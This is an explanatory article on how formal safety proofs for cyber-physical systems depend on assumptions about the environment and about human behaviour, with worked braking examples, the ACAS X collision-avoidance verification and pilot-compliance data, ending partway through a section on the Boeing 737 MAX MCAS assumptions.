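# Incomplete environment models and uncertain human behaviour in the safety verification of AI-enabled cyber-physical systems

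## How a safety proof depends on its model of the world and of people

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on a physical process, such as the motion of an aircraft or car, or changes in a patient's blood glucose. Formal verification can provide stronger evidence of safety than testing by showing, through mathematical proof or exhaustive computation, that a model of the system satisfies a stated property. Chip designers use such methods routinely, and programmers have found many software bugs with them. The results hold for the model, but whether they also hold for a car on the road depends on how well the model covers the road, the weather and the people involved. Engineers don't know all of these conditions at design time.

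Many of these systems have a human in the loop, meaning that their safety depends on what a person does or fails to do. For example, a pilot must follow an alert, or a patient must tell an insulin pump about a meal. A pilot's late response or an icy road can invalidate a safety proof whether or not the system uses machine learning, but a learned component adds something else that is hard to model.

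### System, environment and property

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of the environment, E; and a property, Φ. The verifier returns "yes" if S satisfies Φ in E and "no" otherwise, usually with a counterexample (a behaviour of the model that violates Φ). For emergency braking, S might be the braking software and the car's motion, E the road, the obstacles and the driver, and Φ the requirement that the car never touches an obstacle. The model is typically a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions (brake or don't) with continuous motion that follows differential equations.

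The environment model covers everything outside the system that affects it, including people. Each condition it places on the world or on a person is an assumption, and the result of the proof is conditional on all of them. Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, writes the proof goal as Ψ ⇒ Φ, meaning that if the environment assumption Ψ (psi) holds, then so does the property Φ (phi). An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so when Ψ fails, the theorem remains true but gives no information about, for example, whether a car will hit anything.

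A strong enough assumption makes almost anything provable. If E contains no obstacle within a kilometre of the car, a very bad braking controller will pass verification. Anyone relying on a proof therefore needs to read the assumptions Ψ as carefully as the property Φ.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined how often researchers state their assumptions. They distinguish an abstract guarantee, which holds for a model, from an operational guarantee, which is a testable claim about a real system in real conditions. An abstract guarantee yields an operational one only if the assumptions linking the model to reality are true. From 104 papers they extracted 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees. About 54% of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned modelling choices, while human behaviour was one of several labels that each made up less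 than 6%. The survey left out the literature on human interaction with such systems, so that figure probably understates the attention researchers pay to people. Still, explicit assumptions about people are uncommon in mainstream work on control and verification.

### A car, an obstacle and a 60 m gap

An example with invented numbers shows how much can hang on two assumptions. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a fixed obstacle 60 m ahead. The driver reacts after r seconds, and the car then slows at a constant rate b. With v for the initial speed, the stopping distance is

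v·r + v²/(2b).

If E fixes the reaction time at 1 s and the deceleration at 6 m/s², the car covers 20 m before braking and 33 m while braking. It stops in 53 m, and the proof of Φ takes one line of arithmetic. The cases that follow change one number at a time.

| World | Reaction | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 53 m | stops short |
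| Slower driver | 2.5 s | 6 m/s² | 83 m | 16.7 m/s |
| Slippery road | 1 s | 3 m/s² | 87 m | 12.6 m/s |

The proof for a 60 m gap is correct, and its guarantee fails in two of the three worlds. It has some slack: the car still stops in time with a reaction of up to 1.33 s, or with a deceleration as low as 5 m/s², provided the other number stays where the model put it. (If the obstacle is another moving car, which may itself brake, the formula is longer.)

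Real proofs have the same structure. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) works through the example of a car approaching a stop sign. Its theorem assumes that v² ≤ 2b·d, where d is the distance to the sign and b is the maximum braking rate. With the 60 m gap, this condition is 400 ≤ 720 on the dry road, which is true, and 400 ≤ 360 on the slippery road, which is false. The theorem therefore does not apply on the slippery road, even to a driver with instant reactions. The paper's controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the car could still stop after one more control interval, and the formula for that check also contains b. Fulton and colleagues point out that if the equations of motion do not capture how the car behaves, the safety constraint derived from them is also wrong. Software that enforces the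 constraint will then permit acceleration it should block.

### Why a generous model works for device drivers and fails in traffic

An engineer can repair the model by replacing each single number with an uncertainty set, a range within which the unknown value is assumed to lie. In this example, reaction times range from 1 to 2.5 s and decelerations from 3 to 6 m/s². With the slowest reaction and weakest braking, the car needs 117 m to stop, so the proof for 60 m no longer holds. It would hold again if the car drove at just under 13 m/s (46 km/h) whenever it could see only 60 m ahead.

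This is called over-approximation. The model allows every real behaviour and some impossible ones, so a proof of safety on it also holds in reality. The slowest driver may never meet the slickest road, but including that pair only makes the car drive more slowly than it needs to, which does no harm to safety. An engineer can also keep the model simple and tighten the property to be proved. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes bounding the error between a detailed model and a simpler one, then proving a correspondingly stricter requirement on the simpler one. If the 53 m figure could be wrong by 5 m, the engineer would prove on the simpler model that the car stops at least 5 m short of the obstacle.

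For moving systems, tools often compute a reachable set, meaning all states the modelled system can reach from given starting states, and check that it contains no collision. *Verse* (2026) presents such a tool for scenarios with several moving agents. In one example, the tool allows for sensing error by enlarging the other agents' reachable positions by 0.5 in each direction when it checks whether an agent would switch manoeuvres.

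Over-approximation has worked well for hardware and low-level software. Seshia and colleagues give the examples of cache coherence protocols, which keep several processors' copies of the same memory consistent, and device drivers, through which an operating system controls its hardware. In both, the environment can reach the system only through a well-defined interface. The engineer can therefore use a nondeterministic model, which specifies what may happen but not how likely it is, and let the environment do anything the interface permits. This is a reasonable test for a driver, since a good one should handle every legal sequence of requests.

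The cost is spurious counterexamples, behaviours of the model that violate the property but that the real system could never produce. Programmers have a systematic way to remove them. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010), in *SLAM2*, describe Microsoft's version, which over-approximates the driver's own code:

- The tool reduces the C program to a simplified program with only true/false variables and searches that for a violation.
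- If it finds one, it checks whether the original program could execute the same steps.
- If not, the alarm was false, and the tool adds enough detail to the simplified program to exclude it, then searches again.

The 2010 version cut the false alarm rate from 25.7% to under 4% for one widely used class of Windows drivers, and the rate for a newer class was below 0.05%. Microsoft could then make the check compulsory for its Windows 7 drivers. Mistakes in the environment model can cause false alarms that survive this procedure, because refining the program does not correct those mistakes.

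That loop depends on having the original program to check each alarm against, and no such program exists for a pedestrian. Traffic also lacks the narrow interface. Seshia and colleagues argue that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and that if someone could, over-approximating their behaviour would probably produce so many spurious reports that verification would be useless in practice. This is because, if the model lets a neighbouring car do anything, then in some run that car swerves across at the last moment and no controller can avoid it. The verifier reports that collision, and if the swerve is excluded, it reports a collision caused by a slightly different one.

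Many of these counterexamples are improbable rather than spurious, since drivers do occasionally swerve into the next lane. A purely nondeterministic model cannot express how unlikely a swerve is. The engineer has to either exclude it by assumption, in which case the guarantee does not cover it, or give it a probability and justify the number. Excluding too much behaviour is more dangerous than excluding too little. Ball and colleagues found that the first version of their tool had sometimes constrained its model too tightly, which leads to what they call "false verification", where the tool passes a program that does not satisfy the property being checked.

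### Unknown values, behaviours and objects

An environment model can be incomplete in several ways, which need quite different remedies. Seshia separates uncertainty about parameters, dynamics and variables. Two years later, Seshia's workshop slides *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2021) ranked them by difficulty, with unknown parameters the easiest and unknown agents or objects the hardest.

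When a parameter such as road grip is unknown, the equations are right but one of their values is missing. Engineers can measure or bound that value, though the bound is itself an assumption. Seshia gives 24 to 48 m as the typical braking distance from 20 m/s, depending on the road surface. An uncertainty set built from that range would still exclude the slippery road in the example above, where braking alone takes 67 m.

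Unknown behaviour is harder, because the modeller knows which quantities matter but not how they change. In one of Seshia's scenarios, an automated car drives at 20 m/s past a line of slower cars, any of which might pull out. The car's laser sensor tracks them perfectly, but the designer doesn't know what their drivers will do. Seshia works backwards to an assumption under which the car is safe. The assumption is that, for the next few milliseconds, the nearest car drifts sideways at less than 1 m/s and the one ahead of it at less than 0.5 m/s. The derivation allows 2 s for a 40 m stop, but at constant deceleration that stop takes 4 s. The neighbouring cars then have twice as long to drift across, so the limits should be tighter. Seshia calls such manual reasoning tedious even for a small example and wants algorithms to derive these assumptions in a form that software can check while the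 car is driving.

An unknown object has no variable in the model. If nobody thought of a mattress falling off a lorry, there is no variable whose range could be widened to cover it. The property is also a problem, because "the distance to every object stays above zero" refers to objects the car may not have detected. Seshia proposes a weaker property that covers only the objects the sensors detect, over a short window of time. The substitution is sound only if the weaker property implies the original one during that window. In the scenario it does, because the sensor is assumed to detect every object in the scene, so the proof now depends on that assumption.

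Developers of automated vehicles address part of this problem by declaring an operational design domain, which states the conditions the vehicle is designed to work in, such as roads, weather and speeds. A domain limited to dry roads formally excludes slippery ones, but there must still be a way to detect when the road gets wet. Declaring a domain also offers little help with objects that nobody listed.

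More information would reduce only some of this uncertainty. Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, draws the standard distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge that engineers can reduce with effort, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that no further observation removes. Uncertainty about the grip of the road ahead is mostly epistemic, while the day-to-day variation in one driver's reaction time is closer to aleatoric. Pinto argues that epistemic uncertainty dominates in autonomous systems because the machine must interpret surroundings and goals that a human operator used to interpret.

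### Four ways to model a person

Human behaviour presents all of these difficulties at once, and modellers usually represent it in one of four ways. In the 60 m example on the dry road, the four ways differ mainly in how they treat a reaction time longer than 1.33 s.

- A fixed response within a time limit: the driver brakes within 1 s. This leaves out the person who responds late, does the wrong thing or does nothing.
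- A nondeterministic model: the driver may brake at any moment after half a second, or never. This leaves out how likely each possibility is, so the verifier rejects the 60 m gap because of a driver who never brakes.
- A stochastic model, which gives probabilities to what may happen: reaction times follow some distribution, and the result is a probability of collision. This leaves out whatever makes real drivers depart from that distribution, such as fatigue or a phone.
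- A model learned from data: an algorithm fits the driver's behaviour to recordings. This leaves out people and situations that the recordings do not contain.

Fulton and colleagues add that a safety result from a nondeterministic model means little unless the model is complete, covering every action the other agents might take. An analyst who excludes "never brakes" to get the proof through is again assuming that braking happens within a time limit. Seshia and colleagues discuss models learned through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from people's behaviour the goals they seem to be pursuing. Its accuracy depends on which features of the situation the designer included and on the amount and quality of the data. They want the model to represent the uncertainty in what the algorithm learned, for instance by using a range of probabilities where a single figure would suggest more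 confidence than the data support.

### Proof, testing and monitoring

Engineers use proof, testing and monitoring to answer different questions, although the three are sometimes treated as stronger and weaker versions of the same thing. A proof shows that Φ holds for every behaviour the model allows, whereas a test shows only what happened in the cases tried. Falsification is a form of testing that uses a directed search, usually in simulation, to look for a case that violates the property. If the search finds nothing, a violation may still exist. A runtime monitor is software that checks during operation whether an assumption or a safety property still holds. Engineers use it to find out whether the world currently matches the model.

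Pinto describes a tradeoff between testing and formal verification. Tests are incomplete because nobody can try every input, but they can run on the real system and so need no model of it. Formal verification is exhaustive, but it needs a model, and its algorithms typically scale badly as the model grows. Testing alone is not practical for automated cars. Pinto cites a RAND Corporation estimate that it would take 10 billion miles of driving to show with confidence that their fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers.

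Tests can also miss what the proof misses. A thousand runs on a dry track with an alert driver could all match the 53 m calculation and would reveal nothing about the slippery road. One response is to test the model itself against the place where the system will operate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) considers a system that has been verified for an environment E and is then deployed in a different one, E′. The method uses new data from E′ to estimate how well the old model still describes the system's behaviour. The same doubt about the model motivates monitoring. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, hold that any model of the real world is necessarily incomplete, and that the guarantee lapses once the actual environment falls outside it. *Engineering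 Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a recent overview that counts erroneous human behaviour among the sources of uncertainty, identifies combining formal and non-formal techniques as a key area for further work.

A monitor helps only if it warns early enough. Suppose the car in the example measures road grip through its brakes. It detects that the road is slippery when it starts braking, 40 m from the obstacle, and it needs 67 m to stop. If it had detected this before the obstacle came into view, it could have slowed to 16 m/s and stopped in 59 m.

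## Aircraft collision advisories and the pilot who must follow them

Like a runtime monitor, an alarm meant for a person must go off early enough for that person to act. Airliners carry such an alarm to prevent mid-air collisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in the 1970s after a series of collisions, and later started work on a successor, ACAS X. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, when one becomes a threat, issue an advisory to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, but the protection depends on the pilot following it.

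Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out when this advice is provably safe and checked the results against a version of ACAS X then under development. The system they studied contains no machine learning, but the case is useful here because its assumptions about the pilot are numerical and can be compared with existing radar data.

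In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, an earlier overview of the project, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) expected ACAS X to enter service around 2020. In *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs*, a report for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) still assumed that every aircraft in their data carried TCAS II, the version that European rules required. These accounts do not make clear how widely airlines have fitted ACAS X by 2026.

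### A table of scores

ACAS X tries to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft (152 m) of each other horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically. These distances define a puck-shaped region centred on the pilot's own aircraft. The other aircraft, called the intruder, must stay out of this region.

The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action chosen at that step. The actions are the possible advisories, and the probabilities describe how the two aircraft might climb, descend or turn, with or without an advisory. A near mid-air collision carries a large penalty and each advisory a small one, since pilots will not accept a system that interrupts them constantly. The designers used dynamic programming, an optimisation method, to compute a table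 of the expected total score of every action in every state on a grid. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest grid points, makes some adjustments for factors such as closeness to the ground, and picks the action with the best score.

ACAS X can issue 16 advisories about vertical speed, as well as "clear of conflict", which asks for nothing, and a special advisory for encounters with several intruders. It never asks for a turn. The specification also states how the pilot should respond. Three of the advisories show the pattern, with g standing for the acceleration due to gravity:

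| Advisory | Vertical speed required | Pilot starts within | Vertical acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | zero or descending | 5 s | at least g/4 |
| Climb | at least 1,500 ft/min up | 5 s | at least g/4 |
| Strengthened climb | at least 2,500 ft/min up | 3 s | at least g/3 |

The last row covers advisories that reinforce an earlier one. The specified response to these is quicker and firmer, on the assumption that a pilot who is already responding will comply better.

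### The pilot inside the proof

No advisory can prevent every near mid-air collision. If two aircraft are head-on at the same height and already too close, neither pilot can prevent one. Jeannin and colleagues therefore asked from which relative positions and speeds a given advisory keeps the aircraft apart. They call this set of positions and speeds the advisory's safe region.

They stated the problem in differential dynamic logic, a language for proving properties of hybrid systems, and checked the proofs with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover built for that logic. The central statement has the form

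p → [α] q,

which means that if condition p holds at the start, then q holds after every possible run of the program α. Here p requires the intruder to start in the safe region, and q requires the two aircraft to be more than 500 ft apart horizontally or more than 100 ft apart vertically. The program α is a loop:

1. ACAS X keeps its current advisory or chooses a new one, which must pass the test for the safe region.
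2. The pilot chooses any vertical acceleration a.
3. The aircraft move according to r′ = −r_v, h′ = −v and v′ = a, where r is the horizontal distance, r_v the closing speed, h the intruder's height relative to the pilot's aircraft and v the vertical speed of the pilot's aircraft relative to the intruder.
4. The loop repeats any number of times.

The third step contains the assumption about the pilot. Motion may continue only while the pilot is complying, meaning that the aircraft has either reached the advised vertical speed or is accelerating towards it at the required rate or more. A fuller version of the model adds the reaction delay, during which the pilot may do anything within a set limit on acceleration, including moving the wrong way. After the delay, the program has no runs in which the pilot fails to comply, so the theorem does not cover a pilot who ignores the advisory.

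This combines two of the ways of modelling a person described earlier, a fixed time limit and a nondeterministic choice. Within the rules, the pilot can respond in infinitely many ways, and the proof covers all of them. The main assumptions are these:

- The pilot starts to comply within 5 s at g/4 or more after a first advisory, and within 3 s at g/3 or more after a strengthened one.
- The horizontal velocity of one aircraft relative to the other is constant, which rules out turns by either of them.
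- The intruder's vertical speed is fixed.
- During the delay, the pilot's vertical acceleration stays within a limit, usually g/2.

Jeannin and colleagues defended the straight-line assumptions in 2015 by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. But an intruder with its own collision avoidance system would probably respond to the encounter too, and the model excludes that. It also omits air traffic controllers, although two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002 after TCAS and a controller gave conflicting advice. The modelled pilot also doesn't have to deal with several alerts at once.

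The delay and the accelerations are symbols in the proof, so the theorem holds for any values. An analyst who doubts the 5 s figure can enter 10 s and get a smaller safe region without redoing the proof.

### A climb from level flight

Suppose the pilot is flying level and receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min, which is 25 ft/s. At g/4, or about 8 ft/s², the aircraft needs 3.1 s to reach that speed and gains 39 ft while doing so. It then climbs steadily. With a reaction delay of d seconds, its height gain t seconds after the advisory is

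v(t − d) − v²/(2a),

where v is now 25 ft/s and a is g/4. (The formula applies once the aircraft has reached its climbing speed.) Setting the height to 100 ft gives t = d + 5.6 s. A pilot who takes 5 s to react has gained 100 ft after about 10.6 s, and one who takes 10 s has gained it after about 15.6 s.

If the intruder is level at the same height and the aircraft are closing at 1,000 ft/s (about 590 knots), the advisory must come when they are at least 11,000 ft apart for a pilot who responds in 5 s, and at least 16,000 ft apart for one who takes 10 s. An advisory at 13,000 ft is therefore safe under the 5 s assumption but too late if the pilot takes 10 s.

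This calculation uses the slowest climb that still counts as compliance, which Jeannin and colleagues call the nominal trajectory. A pilot who climbs faster stays above it. An intruder is therefore clear of every compliant path if it stays clear of the puck as it slides along the nominal trajectory and does not pass above it. This reduces infinitely many possible flights to one curve, which can be checked with arithmetic.

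The example also assumes that the pilot flies level while reacting, but the proof has to cover less helpful behaviour. If the pilot accelerates downwards at g/3 for the whole 5 s, the aircraft sinks about 310 ft before it starts to climb, and it takes about 30 s to reach 100 ft above its starting height. Allowing for this behaviour makes the safe region much smaller, which later caused some of the false alarms.

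### Advice that a later advisory can correct

The first version of the work defined an advisory as safe only if following it forever, in any compliant way, would never lead to a near mid-air collision. The ACAS X designers objected that this was too strict. Early in an encounter, the system often stays silent or gives mild advice such as "do not climb", because it can issue a stronger advisory a few seconds later. Such advice fails the strict test even when the system would have resolved the encounter easily.

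Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a second category, "safeable", for advisories that are safe or that later advisories can still make safe. The test for a climb advisory uses the lowest and highest positions the aircraft could have reached by the time the pilot could start following a second advisory. The first advisory passes if the aircraft stays clear of the intruder until then, and if it can afterwards avoid the intruder with either the strongest available climb from the lowest position or the strongest available descent from the highest.

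The highest position exists only if there is a limit on how hard the pilot may climb, so this version adds upper bounds on acceleration and climb rate, typically g/2 and 10,000 ft/min. The pilot must now avoid responding too weakly or far too strongly, and must also follow two advisories on time.

Both tests are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The safeable test, for example, effectively fixes the second advisory at the start, whereas ACAS X can select it based on how the pilot responded to the first. Some advice that fails the test is therefore safe even under the model's assumptions.

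### Checking the real table

Writing the safe and safeable regions as formulas let the team compare them with the table of scores in version 13 of ACAS X. The table has grid points for seven quantities, including the distance between the aircraft, their vertical speeds and the previous advisory, which together make about 648 billion combinations. The team checked them under 16 settings, pairing each of four pairs of reaction delays with each of four sets of acceleration limits. The work took about eight days on ten computers with 48 processor cores each.

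The team counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test and another advisory passed. If no advisory passed, the team counted the state separately as "unresolvable".

The strict test for safe advice covered only the roughly 196 billion states with no previous advisory in force. It found between 14.8 and 15.5 billion counterexamples, depending on the setting, or nearly 8% of those states. Many of these counterexamples are not real dangers. When the team simulated a selection of them with the full system, ACAS X resolved many by issuing a later advisory. Others arise because the test assumes that the pilot does the worst possible thing during the delay, or that an aircraft climbing fast will keep climbing, when in practice it may be more likely to level off.

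The safeable test removed most of these, leaving between 32 and 899 million counterexamples. The figures vary with the delay in a way that looks wrong at first. The table gives the results for the lowest and highest limits on what the pilot may do while reacting. The two delays run from the start of the encounter until the pilot begins to follow the first and second advisories, respectively.

| Delays | Counterexamples, almost no free acceleration | Unresolvable | Counterexamples, up to g/2 | Unresolvable |
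|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s and 1 s | 266 million | 11.0 billion | 399 million | 11.0 billion |
| 1 s and 2 s | 100 million | 11.3 billion | 164 million | 11.7 billion |
| 3 s and 5 s | 39 million | 11.5 billion | 669 million | 12.9 billion |
| 5 s and 7 s | 32 million | 11.6 billion | 899 million | 14.2 billion |

In the second column, a slower pilot produces fewer counterexamples. A state counts as a counterexample only if ACAS X could have given a better advisory, and as the delay grows, fewer states have one. States without one move into the unresolvable column, where the count rises at every step, so fewer counterexamples do not mean that the aircraft are safer with a slow pilot. In the fourth column, the count falls and then rises, because a pilot who may accelerate at g/2 for several seconds can put the aircraft in much more danger.

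Some counterexamples did reveal faults. In one, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,980 ft/min, 600 ft below an intruder that is descending at 1,500 ft/min. They are 4,000 ft apart horizontally and closing at 200 ft/s. If both held their course and speed, they would reach the same height after about 10 s, while still some 1,900 ft apart horizontally, and then pass with 560 ft between them vertically. ACAS X advises "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the aircraft rises only another 68 ft, and the intruder passes about 32 ft above it. The advice would therefore cause a near mid-air collision unless a later advisory changed it. The ACAS X developers had found this behaviour independently in simulation and were correcting it. Jeannin and colleagues traced a very similar case in 2015 to poor estimates of the time until the aircraft would meet.

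A safeable counterexample shows how a pilot's delay can leave no later advisory that would clear the intruder. Two aircraft are descending, 1,500 ft apart horizontally and 300 ft vertically, and closing slowly. The pilot of one is already descending at 2,000 ft/min and is told to maintain that rate. The strongest later advisory in the same direction is to descend at 2,500 ft/min, which adds too little. A reversal would also fail if the pilot follows the first advisory at 5 s and the second at 7 s. An initial advisory of "Do not descend" would have worked.

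Despite its size, this comparison was a test, not a proof, because the team checked the real table only at its grid points, and in flight ACAS X is nearly always between them. The 2015 overview shows how interpolation in the middle of a grid cell can select an advisory that is not the best choice at any corner, so checking the corners can miss it. The comparison also assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and it left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight for the ground, other equipped aircraft and multiple intruders.

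*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes one way to cover whole cells when a neural network makes the decisions. The method finds every action the network could choose anywhere in a cell, then computes all the cells the system could reach next. The paper applies it to a collision avoidance problem inspired by ACAS X and to a simpler problem, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the car problem, trying 100 random points in each of about 340,000 cells missed one action that the exhaustive tool found. The method's guarantee still requires a bound on how far the real motion, including any human error, departs from the equations.

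### An intruder that may manoeuvre

The same research group next relaxed the assumption that the intruder flies a fixed course. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) replaced the hybrid system with a hybrid game, in which two players make independent decisions while the aircraft move continuously. One player is the pilot who receives the advisories. The other controls the intruder and may make whatever moves are worst for that pilot. Although no real intruder tries to collide, a confused one might turn or climb at the wrong moment.

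In the game for vertical manoeuvres, the intruder may change its vertical acceleration at any time, up to a maximum c. The pilot must choose an acceleration without knowing the intruder's, because ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. The pilot wins by accelerating at a_lo + c, where a_lo is the ordinary minimum of g/4, until the aircraft are separating vertically at the advised speed, and then continuing to accelerate at c to offset any acceleration by the intruder. The aircraft therefore separate at least as quickly as they would if the intruder flew straight, so the earlier safe region still applies.

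This requires much harder flying. If the intruder can accelerate at g/4, the pilot must accelerate at g/2, twice the acceleration in the ACAS X specification. Starting from level flight with no delay, the pilot's aircraft still takes 5.6 s to gain 100 ft on an intruder that follows it upwards. By then it is climbing at about 4,200 ft/min, well above the 2,500 ft/min of the strongest advisory. The proof also requires the pilot's aircraft to be capable of accelerating at a_lo + c, so it does not apply if the intruder is more agile.

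The game proof covers more intruder behaviour than the earlier proof but gives a weaker guarantee about the pilot. It shows that a safe response exists whatever the intruder does within its limits, whereas the earlier proof showed that every compliant response is safe. Cleaveland and colleagues note that a stronger claim covering every acceleration the pilot might choose is false if the pilot does not pay attention. The model for vertical manoeuvres also has no reaction delay. A separate model lets the intruder change the horizontal closing speed, but combining that with follow-up advisories was left to future work.

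### How pilots respond in practice

The International Civil Aviation Organization's standard pilot model also assumes 5 s and g/4 for a first TCAS advisory. EUROCONTROL tested this assumption against 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering about nine million flight hours. Michalski and Drozdowski examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 s, but assessed only 1,032 because they could not determine from radar what vertical speed the other 144 required. After 8 s, pilots had followed 38% correctly. In 24% of cases the response was too weak, in 34% the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction, and in 5% the response was excessive.

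The widely known figure of 38% is a poor test of the assumption, because a pilot who waits 5 s and then needs 3.1 s to reach 1,500 ft/min is still slightly short after 8 s. The results after 12 s are a fairer test. By then the model pilot has accelerated for 7 s and changed the vertical speed by almost 3,400 ft/min, enough to turn even a descent of about 1,900 ft/min into the required climb.

| Response after 12 s | Climb (91 cases) | Descend (88 cases) | Level off (695 cases) |
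|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21% | 31% | 63% |
| Excessive | 8% | 3% | 12% |
| Too weak | 55% | 60% | 6% |
| Opposite | 16% | 6% | 19% |

At this point, 55% of responses were correct. The share moving in the opposite direction had halved to 17%, which suggests that many of those pilots had been late rather than defying the advice. Responses to climb and descend advisories, the most demanding kind, were much worse than average. Only 56 of 179 (31%) had reached the required vertical speed, even counting excessive responses, which qualify as compliance for the simpler proof because the advisory sets only a minimum.

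Several features of the data make the true rate uncertain. The radar updates every 4 s, which is nearly as long as the delay being measured, and the tracking software smooths vertical speeds. An advisory also ends once the conflict is over, so the ones still active after 12 s may over-represent slow responses. Michalski and Drozdowski tried a second method that gives credit for the vertical speed a pilot could have achieved from the starting point. According to a summary of the study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, far fewer pilots appeared to do nothing or move the wrong way with this method. The summary says that data recorded on board the aircraft may be needed to decide which method is better, but it still concludes that compliance is low.

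According to *TCAS RA Survey*, other estimates of the share of advisories that pilots did not follow ranged from 1% to 35% before EUROCONTROL surveyed pilots on the subject. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reported full compliance in 68% of experimental runs, although on average pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration. These two figures are compatible if most lapses were short, but a short lapse at the start of an advisory is the reaction delay that the proof limits to 5 s.

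The assumption about strengthened advisories looks even weaker. The specification expects pilots to respond to them within 3 s, and the safeable test relies on a second advisory to make up for an inadequate first one. In the radar data, pilots failed to follow, or flew opposite to, more than half of the second advisories that strengthened or reversed the first. There were only about 30 such cases, too few for a reliable rate, but they don't support the idea that pilots respond better the second time. Compliance with second advisories overall was higher, at 48% after 8 s, because most of them relaxed the original instruction.

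All of these data come from TCAS, and pilots might respond differently to ACAS X, which aims to interrupt them less. But their task is nearly the same, and a new table of scores does not by itself make them react faster. The safe regions that the proof computes with a 5 s delay describe a minority of the climbs and descents that EUROCONTROL measured after 12 s. An analyst could enter longer delays or weaker accelerations into the formulas, which would make advisories earlier and more frequent, but no value would cover a pilot who moves opposite to the advisory throughout.

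These flights were not necessarily all close to disaster. EUROCONTROL found cases in which the vertical gap shrank considerably after an incorrect response, but FlightGlobal reported that there were too few for statistically significant conclusions about safety. Non-compliance was also frequent at high altitude, which does not fit well with the common explanation that pilots ignore advisories at low altitude because they can see the other aircraft.

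Sometimes TCAS cannot give the pilot instructions to follow. In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 airline flights, 1.4% had TCAS switched off, out of service or not installed, and another 0.6% spent at least 5 minutes in a mode that warns of traffic but gives no instructions. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that crews selected the wrong mode in most of the latter cases.

Manufacturers have tried to make pilots respond more as the model assumes. Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace and another that helps the crew follow them using the autopilot and flight director, the display that shows a pilot how to steer. Pritchett and Fleming found that training worked, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. An automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced it for advisories to climb through the intruder's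 altitude.

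## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed pilot reaction

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), used no machine learning, and Boeing's safety case for it was an engineering assessment, not a formal proof. The crashes are relevant here because official reports document how an assumption about pilots entered that assessment. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in about 4 s, even less than the 5 s that collision avoidance systems allow for a response to a first advisory.

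### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. At a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Adjusting the stabiliser's angle, called trimming, changes how hard a pilot must pull or push on the control column to hold the nose steady.

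The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the original version of MCAS worked as follows:

1. It became active when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted and an angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a threshold.
2. It moved the stabiliser to bring the nose down.
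3. Once the reading fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still high after they did so, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again 5 s later.

A single sensor could trigger this sequence. If it was stuck at a high reading, the third step never happened, and the fourth repeated each time the pilots trimmed. The crew could break the cycle by extending the flaps or by setting two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor from electrical commands. After using the switches, they had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

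The pilots' switches also moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives 0.27° per second for MCAS and 0.2° per second for the switches with the flaps up. At those rates, undoing a 9 s MCAS movement takes about 12 s of continuous trimming. A pilot who lets go after 6 s has undone only half of it when the next MCAS movement begins.

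### How the hazard class depended on the pilot

Aircraft manufacturers list possible failures in a functional hazard assessment and classify each as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how much analysis and redundancy the design needs. The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), does not allow any single failure to lead to a catastrophic condition, but it allows a system whose failure is only "major" to have no backup.

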